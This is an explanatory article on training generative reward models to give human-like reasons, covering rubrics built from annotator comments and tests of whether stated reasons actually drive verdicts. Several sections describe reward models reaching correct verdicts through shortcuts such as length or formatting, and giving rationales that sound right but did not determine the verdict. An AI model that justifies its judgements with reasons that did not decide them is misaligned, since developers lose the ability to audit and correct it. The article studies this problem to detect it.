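# Training reward models to reason like human judges: rubrics built from human rationales, and tests of faithfulness

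## Background: reward models, written justifications and rubrics

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares answers, and developers use its output to train another model. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a language model to do what people want when no program can check the result, as with tone, helpfulness or the quality of a story. Some reward models give only a number, while generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In 2026, several research groups began training generative reward models to give the same reasons as human judges, as well as reach the same verdicts.

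*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then gather human comparisons of answers to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the language model, now called the policy model, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy model to produce answers that score higher. Developers use a reward model because people could not rate every answer produced during training. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, which made this method familiar, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy model close to the fine-tuned model it started from, because long optimisation against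 an imperfect reward model tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

### Scores and written verdicts

The older and still common design is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number, s. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

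P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

The probability that A is preferred approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 0.73. Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. A score of 2 means nothing by itself because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

A generative reward model judges the same material but responds in text. Its prompt contains instructions on how to judge, the user's request and, typically, two answers. The model writes a rationale, which gives the reasons for its decision, and then a verdict such as "A is better than B". Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge", and further training can make it a better judge.

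The evidence is mixed on whether written justifications make verdicts more accurate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, but take longer to score responses. The textbook still places generative models behind scalar ones on reward-model tests. The kind of task probably explains part of the disagreement. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), one strong scalar model did slightly better on writing than on reasoning (67.7% against 65.9%), while a generative one did worse on writing (62.4% against 65.7%). Accuracy alone is therefore a weak argument for written justifications, and the case for them has to rest partly on the other arguments.

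### Training on verdicts alone

In an invented example, a user asks for a note telling a neighbour that a parcel is waiting at number 12 and can be collected after six. Answer A is "Hello, I took in a parcel for you this morning. It is at number 12, and you can collect it any time after six." Answer B is "Hi! Your parcel is here. Pick it up from our location at a time that suits." Human judges prefer A because B leaves out the house number and the hour.

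Developers often train generative reward models on such pairs with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, so it does not need the second network that an earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, uses to estimate expected reward. The reward model samples a group of judgements of one pair, and each judgement receives a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the human label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm calculates each judgement's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the judgement's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model to make the text of judgements with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

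With four judgements of the parcel notes, the numbers might come out like this:

| Reason written | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B leaves out the house number and the hour | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| A is longer and more thorough | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| A has the more polite greeting | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| B is friendlier | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ 0.58 and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. GRPO applies a judgement's advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in it, including the reasons. The remark about the greeting therefore gets the same advantage as the remark about the missing address.

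If only one of the four judgements is correct, its advantage is +1.73, three times as large as in the table. This happens on pairs the model usually gets wrong, where a single correct judgement is fairly likely to be a lucky guess. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group gives no useful signal. So once the model picks A every time, training on the pair no longer changes its reasons, good or bad.

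Verdict-only training is reinforcement learning that rewards a reward model for the correct verdict and ignores its reasons. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a general limitation of this approach. The expected reward is the probability of a correct verdict, summed over all the rationales that might precede it, so two reward models with the same accuracy earn the same expected reward, however different their reasons.

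A coin toss picks the better of two answers half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is strong evidence of correct working because so many other answers are possible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the two-way choice therefore invites guessing, and they found that correct verdicts often rest on poor reasons.

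Training on verdicts alone can still make a judge more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with GRPO, using eight judgements per prompt and a reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict. A model with four billion parameters went from 60.0% to 83.2% agreement with the labels of a larger reference model. To discourage the model from favouring whichever answer came first, they added a bonus of 1 to correct judgements when it chose correctly with the two answers in either order. The bonus had practically no effect because it doubled every correct reward in a group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling. Replacing the 1s in the table with 2s shows this. They also found that the more accurate judge often trains the worse policy model, which is a reason not to evaluate reward models on accuracy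 alone.

### Two kinds of rubric

To reward reasons, developers need something to check them against. They usually use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria or reasons. The word comes from education, where a rubric tells markers what to look for. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and open to independent checking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) represents a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}.

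Some rubrics are written before anyone has seen an answer, based on the request or on general principles. For instance, Liu and colleagues describe a method called TICK that breaks an instruction into yes-or-no questions. For the parcel note, the criteria might be that it gives the house number, gives the hour, and tells the neighbour the parcel is theirs. Scoring can be very simple. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a language model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction passed. Answer A would get 3/3 and answer B 1/3.

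Other rubrics are built from the reasons people gave about particular answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split human judges' free-form comments on a pair of answers into atomic reasons, each a single self-contained point that a grader can check. The parcel notes would yield two reasons, that B leaves out the house number and that B leaves out the hour. Graders use this kind of list to check a judgement, whereas they use the criteria above to check an answer. The first judgement in the table covers both reasons. The remark about greater length covers neither, although its verdict is correct.

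Each kind has a weakness that the other partly offsets. Criteria written in advance apply to any answer, but their author has to foresee what can go wrong. Few people drafting criteria for a parcel note would think to rule out an invented storage fee, so a note that included one could still score 3/3. Liu and colleagues warn that when a rubric misses an important requirement, the reward can mislead even though the written feedback is fluent. Human judges who read the note would catch the fee at once, but their reasons apply only to the answers they read and include only what they bothered to write down. Sun and colleagues raise a related objection to any reference list, which is that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims.

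The distinction between rubrics and written justifications is becoming less clear in practice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics towards ones that models generate for each case. In *RightDiff* (2026), the reward model first looks for the differences between two answers and then derives its criteria from those differences. Such criteria depend on the particular answers, as human reasons do, but because a model generates them, someone has to check whether they resemble the reasons people would have given.

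### Why the reasons matter

Written justifications and rubrics help developers audit and correct a reward model. A probability of 0.73 that A is better than B doesn't explain the preference, but a developer can at least read and dispute a stated reason or a list of passed and failed criteria. If the model correctly prefers A but gives the reason "A is longer", the developer can train away that habit with examples in which the longer answer is worse. With only the score, the developer could do nothing but relabel the pair, which wouldn't help because the label was already right.

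Most of the 2026 work aims to make reward models resist shortcuts. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that reward models can learn to favor features that merely accompany good answers in the training data, such as length or formatting, and that a policy model trained against them will amplify those features. A reward model that chose A for its length would teach the policy model to write longer notes, whether or not they included an address. A training method that rewarded only the right reason should weaken the incentive to use that shortcut, but it might also teach the reward model to state the right reason while still judging by length.

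Because of that possibility, claims about a reward model's "reasoning" need to be separated into three questions. Are the model's reasons human-like? Did those reasons determine its verdict? If the model works from a rubric, did it apply the rubric's meaning or react to its wording?

### Human-like, faithful, or neither

Human-likeness is how far a model's stated reasons agree with those that human judges gave. Faithfulness is how far the stated reasons actually determined the verdict. This distinction follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates faithfulness from "plausibility", meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Human-likeness is a little narrower than plausibility because the comparison is with reasons that people recorded, not with whatever a reader finds persuasive. To show why the difference matters, the paper gives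 the example of a judge in court who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the prediction. That judge may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

The first judgement of the parcel notes says that A is better because B leaves out the house number and the hour, which matches the human reasons completely. Suppose an experimenter pads B with pleasantries until it is longer than A, still without an address or an hour, and the reward model switches its verdict to B. The missing details cannot have decided the original case, so length, or something that goes with length, must have. The judgement is therefore human-like but unfaithful. If the same model had written "A is longer", its judgement would have been faithful though not human-like, and a developer would have learnt more from it.

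Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanations nor human-provided labels. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human labels record what a model should do, but a test of faithfulness has to work equally well when the model is wrong. A reward for matching human reasons therefore directly trains a model to give human-like reasons, which will be faithful only by luck or through some further mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg make nearly the same point about systems that learn to produce explanations from human examples, arguing that nothing guarantees those explanations are faithful.

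One fair objection is that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind systems that wrote the explanation after the decision, whereas a generative reward model writes it before, so the verdict can depend on the text. But the model can still see both answers when it reaches the verdict and can judge them directly. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves warn that even when a design looks self-explanatory, that is only a claim that needs testing.

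Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured them separately in language models and found a positive correlation, though the sample was small and another language model graded plausibility. Human-like reasons might therefore be weak evidence of faithful ones, but they cannot replace a test. Test results will usually show a degree of faithfulness rather than a simple yes or no, and Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree anyway.

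Rubric application matters when the reward model receives a rubric as part of its input. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* stresses that ambiguity and other features of a rubric's language affect the results of training. Suppose the criterion is "The note states a location and a time for collection", and answer B contains the words "location" and "time" but states neither. A model that passes B on this criterion has matched the words instead of checking whether the note gives the information. An experimenter can test for this by rephrasing the criterion as "The neighbour could collect the parcel using this note alone" or by turning it into its opposite. If the model applies the criterion correctly, its result should stay about the same after the rephrasing and reverse after the negation. The model's rationale for passing B, "B mentions a location and a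 time", could still be entirely faithful, because the matching words produced the pass.

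## How human reasons are collected and turned into rubrics

Lai and colleagues note that few datasets contain both verdicts and detailed human comments. One is HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA published in 2025. Three projects have since turned its comments into criteria a grader can check, and they differ most in what they do when annotators disagree.

### Who wrote the comments

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comments from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. The prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, and two different language models answered each one. Three to five annotators read both answers and wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each, opening with a set phrase that rated it anywhere from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The prompts cover general requests, science and engineering, coding, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators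 for science needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree, and those for coding needed either a relevant qualification or experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset for which annotators compared the two answers directly. They scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified the score in one or two sentences. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, of which 46% are general requests, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% science. According to NVIDIA's dataset card, each pair comes with the scores and reasons of up to three annotators.

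The team kept the three scores that agreed most with one another, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining scores was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the weighting makes large differences count more than small ones. The figure somewhat overstates the annotators' agreement because the filter had already removed the sharpest disagreements. It also covers only the verdicts, so two annotators who both chose "much better" count as agreeing fully, even if one objected to a factual error and the other to the tone.

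The reasons annotators gave partly reflect their instructions. They had to put correctness ahead of clarity, and could prefer an answer for its length only to break a tie. For code, they also had to check whether the program contained enough explanatory comments. Words about length or detail appear in 38.0% of their justifications for code, against 31.3% for general requests, and Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments is the likely cause of the difference.

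The length allowed for a justification also affects which reasons appear in it. An earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, did not limit justifications to one or two sentences. They averaged 483 characters, compared with 215 in the newer dataset, and 67.7% of them contain a word about correctness, compared with 49.4%. Annotators probably cared about correctness just as much in both, but the short format left less room to say so. The absence of a reason from a short justification is therefore weak evidence that the reason played no part. The procedure also does not establish that the reason an annotator wrote down was the one behind their judgment.

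### Splitting comments into atomic reasons

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, a separate team from the one at NVIDIA, used GPT-5 to turn the comments into atomic reasons. They gave it the conversation, both answers and the annotators' comments, and instructed it to keep only points that identify a specific fault, merge duplicates, and drop vague remarks, neutral statements and statements that contradict each other. GPT-5 may use the longer comments to make a brief remark more specific, but it must not add its own judgements. It also lists the sentences it discarded and explains why it discarded each one, so a person can check what it removed.

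The resulting benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, 250 from each domain, with an average of 4.37 reasons per pair. The team kept only pairs with three to seven reasons because longer and shorter lists often came from poor feedback. This rule probably also removes some good feedback, since a careful annotator may have little else to write when one serious error decides the comparison. The parcel notes, for example, would have been excluded because they give only two reasons.

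The team inspected 93 random cases by hand and found that the atomic reasons faithfully reflected the comments. The sample is small, so even if all 93 passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The check also compared the reasons only with the comments, which can themselves be wrong.

One published example shows how this happens. A user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer said that Geoffrey Howe, not Hurd, may have spoken of being "mesmerized" by her, and that this was a metaphor. One annotator complained that the answer had not pointed out the wrong name, although it did so in its opening words. Another comment contradicted this complaint, and the complaint does not appear in the final list. The list does include the criticism that the answer failed to refute the hypnosis claim directly, which is debatable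 because the answer said the remark was not a claim of hypnosis. The rule about contradictions can therefore remove a mistaken reason only if another annotator contradicts it.

For a second test set, CW-Atomic, three annotators compared each of 350 pairs of creative writing, ranging from fiction to film reviews, and supported their judgements with evidence from the text. The team removed the 41% of pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving 207, so the set is a poor guide to how a reward model handles writing that readers disagree about. The paper is not entirely clear about what counted as disagreement. The main text says the team removed such cases, but an appendix says the team resolved them through review and aggregation rules. Both could be true if one refers to verdicts and the other to reasons.

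The two sets also record different things. For CW-Atomic, Gemini 3 Flash merged the annotators' comments and kept both praise and criticism. The annotators were told to judge writing quality, not factual accuracy, but they did not always do so. In one published example, their main objection to a popular science article was that it mistook a device called Oz for a professor.

### Extracting yes/no principles

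In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) converted the longer HelpSteer3 comments into principles that an answer either satisfies or does not. In their example, an annotator praises some corrected code but wishes it had an inline comment where "<=" became "<". From this they extract "inline comments: no", along with several principles that the code satisfies.

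The conversion has four steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek-V3 reads a comment and lists the principles it applies to the answer. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and adds "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. A text-matching program compares each quotation with the comment and rejects the principle if the words don't plausibly come from there. This removed 2.2% of principles. In early trials without quotations, the model frequently made principles up.
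3. The team removes "helpfulness", which turns up only because every comment opens with that rating, and all principles marked "partially" (13.8%), because annotators mean different things by partial success.
4. An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. A principle survives only if every other annotator of that answer has one with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

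The last step removed far more than the others. Of 1.2 million initial principles, about 100,000 remained, or about 33,000 after counting the three annotators' matching versions as one. Wang and colleagues, who would rather lose valid principles than train on wrong ones, call this "high-precision and low-recall". The remaining principles are also very general. There are only 1,414 distinct ones, and 55% are single words such as "clarity".

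To check the extraction, three volunteers judged whether the extracted principle and its yes or no matched the comment in each of 126 cases. The majority agreed with the extraction in 112 cases (88.9%), so about one in nine failed the check. Agreement among the volunteers was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.447, but kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. When nearly all the answers are "yes", raters would often agree by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If about 89% of all the volunteers' answers were "yes", chance agreement would be about 80%, and a kappa of 0.447 would mean that two volunteers gave the same answer about 89% of the time.

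### One set of comments, converted both ways

The two methods can give very different results for the same comments. In another of the Alibaba team's published examples, a user asks which season of the television series *Continuum* has people's minds wiped for not paying taxes. All three annotators favour Response 1. The table shows their main comments as the paper prints them, in shortened form. The second column follows the published list of atomic reasons. The third shows the results of applying the RLBFF method by hand, so DeepSeek-V3's wording might differ slightly.

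| Comment | Atomic reason? | Yes/no principle | Do all three annotators share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: Response 2 invents an investigation into mysterious deaths | Yes | accuracy: no | No, annotator 3 does not mention accuracy |
| Annotator 2: Response 2 says the mind-wiping was a form of debt collection, without support | Yes | accuracy: no | No, for the same reason |
| Annotator 3: Response 2 is confusing and keeps mentioning social control | Yes | clarity: no | No |
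| Annotator 1: Response 1 includes an irrelevant detail about Jason's father | Yes | relevance: no | No |
| Annotator 3: Response 1 is concise | No, it is praise | conciseness: yes | No |

The first method produces four reasons and the second produces none, although the verdict was unanimous. Even without the consensus step, the second method would reduce two separate fabrications in Response 2 to "accuracy: no", which a reward model could match without identifying either one. The first method lists the fabrications separately but omits what annotator 3 liked about the better answer. It also includes a fault in the better answer, so a reward model's reasons would have to include a criticism of the answer it chose to match the whole list.

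### What a consensus filter discards

The *Continuum* comments are probably not unusual. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA kept three comments per answer because they observed that annotators can find different faults in an answer even when they rate it similarly. The RLBFF totals give a rough idea of how common this is. HelpSteer3 has about 81,600 answers with comments. If the 33,000 distinct principles that remained are spread at about 1.27 per answer, the average the team reports per comment, then all the annotators share a principle on only about 26,000 answers. That is about a third, even though the team had already removed the largest differences in ratings. The true share is likely to be higher, since a threshold of 0.8 will miss some paraphrases, but annotators clearly agree on verdicts more often than on reasons.

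The filter removes some reasons that should be removed. For example, it would remove the one from the annotator who overlooked the correction of Geoffrey Hurd's name. After reading early comments, the NVIDIA team also had the informal impression that annotators whose ratings differed from the rest were usually mistaken. But that doesn't mean an unusual reason for a shared rating is mistaken, because the other annotators may have missed the problem or run out of space.

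A consensus filter, which keeps only the reasons that all annotators give, discards subtle faults far more often than obvious ones. Suppose each of three annotators independently mentions a real fault with probability p. All three mention it with probability p³, and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. For an obvious fault that 90% of annotators would mention, these probabilities are 73% and 99.9%. For a subtle one that 30% would mention, they are 2.7% and 66%. The filter therefore discards nearly all the subtle faults, including those that take a web search or specialist knowledge to find. A reward model that relies on length or formatting would be most likely to miss these same faults.

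RLBFF treats each surviving principle as a separate yes/no question, so losing a principle mainly means less training data. The loss is more serious when a grader compares a model's rationale with a list of reasons that is supposed to be complete, because a valid reason missing from the list looks wrong. In that case it makes sense to pool the annotators' reasons, as HelpSteer3-Atomic does, and accept that some will be one person's mistake.

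Pooling also sets a standard that individual people don't meet. In the *Continuum* example, the printed comments contain four reasons. Annotator 1 mentioned two of them and the other two annotators mentioned one each, so they would score 50%, 25% and 25% against the combined list. A reward model that recovers half of a pooled list may be doing as well as a typical annotator, so its score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

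### Reference rationales written by a model

For R-Align, Lai and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro write one complete reference rationale for each pair rather than a list of reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of three annotators. The researchers instruct it to treat the annotators' findings as fact and to follow the majority's preference. If annotators disagree, it should favor an annotator who points out an objective error over one who objects to tone or style, and give little weight to nitpicking. It must write in a single voice, without mentioning the annotators.

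Ranking facts above tone preserves the mention of a subtle factual error that only one annotator spotted, which a consensus filter would lose. But the researchers chose that ranking, not the annotators. If two annotators preferred a condolence letter for its warmth and a third preferred it for getting a date right, the reference rationale could end up stressing the date. Someone reading the finished rationale couldn't tell that the annotators had disagreed.

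Most of R-Align's training data has verdicts but no comments. For these pairs, Gemini 3 Pro receives the prompt, both answers and the correct label, with instructions to explain why the preferred answer is better rather than decide the winner itself. If it finds no important difference, it should explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justify the label.

These rationales are not evidence of human reasons, because the label records only which answer won. If the person who chose answer A of the parcel notes did so because it was longer, Gemini would still very likely write about the missing house number. If the person clicked the wrong button, Gemini would still have to justify the choice. A reward model that learns to match these rationales learns to explain labels as Gemini 3 Pro does, which is different from learning to reason like the annotators. It could still be useful,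 and may even give better reasons than the annotators had.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that human comments would be preferable and that a pair can have several valid explanations. They argue that the problem is small in practice because other strong models usually give rationales that agree with the references, which suggests that good preference data has a fairly objective logic. This is convincing for some of their data. For example, when one of two solutions to a mathematics problem contains an error, that error is almost certainly why it lost. The argument is much less convincing for stories or advice, where strong models might agree because their training was similar.

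*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model's criteria can replace a person's. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each of 1,147 pairs of answers taken from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3. They saw only the user's instruction, not the answers, so they wrote the criteria in advance, not as reasons for a preference. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer combined their drafts, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on.

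The researchers then tested the same judge models with rubrics the models had written themselves and with the human ones. With their own rubrics, the models were about 27 percentage points less accurate. Extra computation kept improving results with the human rubrics but made little difference with the model-written ones, so choosing the criteria seems to be harder for the models than applying them. The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed requirements that people take for granted. For instance, a request for a walking tour for elderly visitors implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

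The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult ones, such as pairs where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted, or where judge models had made several reasoning errors. The result also doesn't apply directly to R-Align, because Gemini 3 Pro is given both answers and the label before it writes, which makes an overlooked requirement easier to notice. The human rubrics had been through a consensus filter of their own, and judges still did far better with them than with the models' rubrics. Two people may well agree on more when they think about the same instruction than when they explain the same verdict in a sentence or two.

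## How often current models reach the right verdict for reasons people did not give

Researchers have compared models' reasons with human ones, and estimate that models reach anywhere from under 2% to over 60% of their correct verdicts for reasons people did not give. The rate depends on the model, the dataset and the way of counting. Nearly all the models they tested came out in 2025 or earlier. Stronger models generally did better, so the rates for the best models of late 2026 are probably lower.

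### Why a two-way choice invites guessing

Suppose a reward model has sound reasons for a share s of its judgements and always gets those right. On the remaining pairs it tosses a coin. Then:

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

lucky share of correct verdicts = (1 − s)/(1 + s)

If s is 0.5, the model is 75% accurate, about the same as good models on HelpSteer3, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

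A model that relies on a shortcut, such as preferring longer answers, usually does better than chance because longer answers are often better. If a shortcut picks the right answer 70% of the time and sound reasons always do, a model could reach 75% accuracy with sound reasons for only 17% of its judgements, and 78% of its correct verdicts would rest on the shortcut. In practice, sound reasons don't always lead to the labelled answer, because people disagree about many pairs and some labels are mistaken. A model could therefore have sound reasons for nearly all its judgements and still be only 75% accurate. Accuracy is thus a poor measure of how many correct verdicts rest on sound reasons, and estimating that share requires examining the reasons themselves.

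In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared how often models reach a correct result through flawed reasoning, which they call "outcome-process inconsistency", on mathematics problems and on response pairs from HelpSteer3. For the mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each model's working and final answer against a correct solution. For the pairs, a simple program checked the verdict, and Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how closely the model's critique resembled the human one.

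Correct answers in mathematics almost never came with flawed reasoning. On the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26.1% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 33.6%, and a specialised seven-billion-parameter reward model from the RM-R1 series with 44.2%. This difference is expected if many correct verdicts on the pairs are guesses, since guessing rarely solves a mathematics problem.

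One of the team's examples concerns the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly preferred answer A, but its explanation was that both answers were factually correct and A was better structured. The human judge wrote that B was inaccurate because it blamed the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

The team also found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. This is not very surprising, because the human critique explains why one response is better, and a critique that argues for the other can hardly resemble it.

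### Counting the human reasons a model finds

Binghai Wang and colleagues, who built the HelpSteer3-Atomic benchmark, measure reasons with a score they call Rationale Consistency. It is the average share of the human reasons that a model's own reasons cover, and the calculation has four steps:

1. The model lists five reasons, the most important first, and then gives its verdict.
2. A rationale grader, which is another language model, compares this list with the human atomic reasons. It gives each match a score from 0 to 1. A reason that only partly makes the human point might get 0.25 or 0.5, and a vague one gets 0.
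3. The matching is one-to-one, so each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human reason. Otherwise a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" could earn credit several times over.
4. The matching scores for a pair are added up and divided by the number of human reasons. Rationale Consistency is the average of the results over all pairs.

In one published case, a user asked for powerful advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. Human judges preferred answer B and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

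| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name Tips | Matched | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Matched | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Matched | Missed |
| Share of human reasons found | 3/4 | 0/4 |

The reasons o3-mini gave for preferring B were its heading, "Under 100 Characters", its emoji and its clear label for each option. The response cited the heading's claim to respect the limit but gave no sign that the model had counted the characters, so the model might have rated an answer with the same heading and longer slogans just as highly.

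Weaker judgements can earn partial credit. For a story with two characters called Hinata, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that one answer "has a Hinata dragon". The grader gave it 0.25 for touching on the confusion between the characters and nothing for the other two reasons people gave, for a score of 8.3%.

The team tested 19 models on the 1,000 pairs, and the highest Rationale Consistency was only about 0.4. More accurate models generally had higher Rationale Consistency, but there were exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but had much lower Rationale Consistency.

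Binghai Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a model gives the right label for the wrong reasons. The term is an unfortunate choice because in AI safety research it usually means that a model hides its own aims to get through training. These experiments give no evidence that o3-mini was hiding anything.

A score of 0.4 may also be better than it looks, because a single annotator might not score much higher against a list pooled from several people. The five-reason limit lowers the maximum score slightly, since a model can match at most five of seven human reasons. The differences between models are easier to interpret, because the same lists and limit applied to all of them.

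### Counting correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues test more narrowly whether the model found what decided the comparison. Their grader picks out the decisive factors in a reference rationale, such as a factual error or a missed instruction, and checks whether the model's rationale explicitly names them. It then marks the model's rationale as a whole correct or incorrect.

In their example, a user froze during a presentation. Answer A offers sympathy and a few steps for recovering, and answer B gives a clinical account of anxiety. The reward model prefers A because its bulleted list is easier to scan. The reference rationale is that A is kind to someone who is upset. The reward model's verdict is right, but the grader would reject its rationale.

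From these marks the team calculates two scores:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a rejected rationale ÷ all correct verdicts

Fidelity Score = correct verdicts with an accepted rationale ÷ all pairs

The Fidelity Score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). For the reward model RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, that is 74.7% × (1 − 0.59) ≈ 30.6%. The table gives selected results as percentages.

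| Model | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: spurious correctness | HelpSteer3: Fidelity Score | RewardBench 2: spurious correctness | PPE-Preference: spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 68.6 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5-thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
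| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, these models are within six percentage points of one another in accuracy, but their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. If every verdict came from either sound reasoning or a random guess, the formula above would put each model's spurious correctness between 25% and 35%. RRM-32B is far above that range, which suggests it uses shortcuts that are more accurate than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro is far below it, possibly because many of its "wrong" verdicts are reasoned disagreements with the label.

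Lai and colleagues also conclude that models have less spurious correctness when they reason at length before answering. This holds for GPT-5 (whose rate fell from 20.5% to 11.7% on HelpSteer3), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose on all three datasets, from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, so more reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that the rationale includes the decisive point.

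### Why the measures disagree

Gemini 3 Pro is among the stronger models on Rationale Consistency, where the best find only about 40% of the human reasons. Yet Lai and colleagues reject its rationale for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons is 26.1% by one count and 12.4% by another, even though both use HelpSteer3. The measures differ in several ways at once:

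| Measure | What the model's reasons must match | Source of the reference | Judgements included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency | Every human reason, with partial credit | Human comments, split into atomic reasons | All |
| Outcome-process inconsistency | The human critique, closely enough | Human comments | Correct verdicts |
| Spurious correctness | The decisive factors | A rationale by Gemini 3 Pro, which draws on human comments only for HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts |

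The most important difference is probably that Rationale Consistency counts all the human reasons, while Lai and colleagues' grader looks for the decisive ones. A judge of the Tips advertisements who wrote only that A never mentions the product would give one of the four human reasons, for a Rationale Consistency of 25%. The grader would probably accept that rationale, because an advertisement that doesn't name the product fails at its main purpose. A judge who mentioned only the hashtags would also score 25%, but the grader would probably reject that rationale as beside the point.

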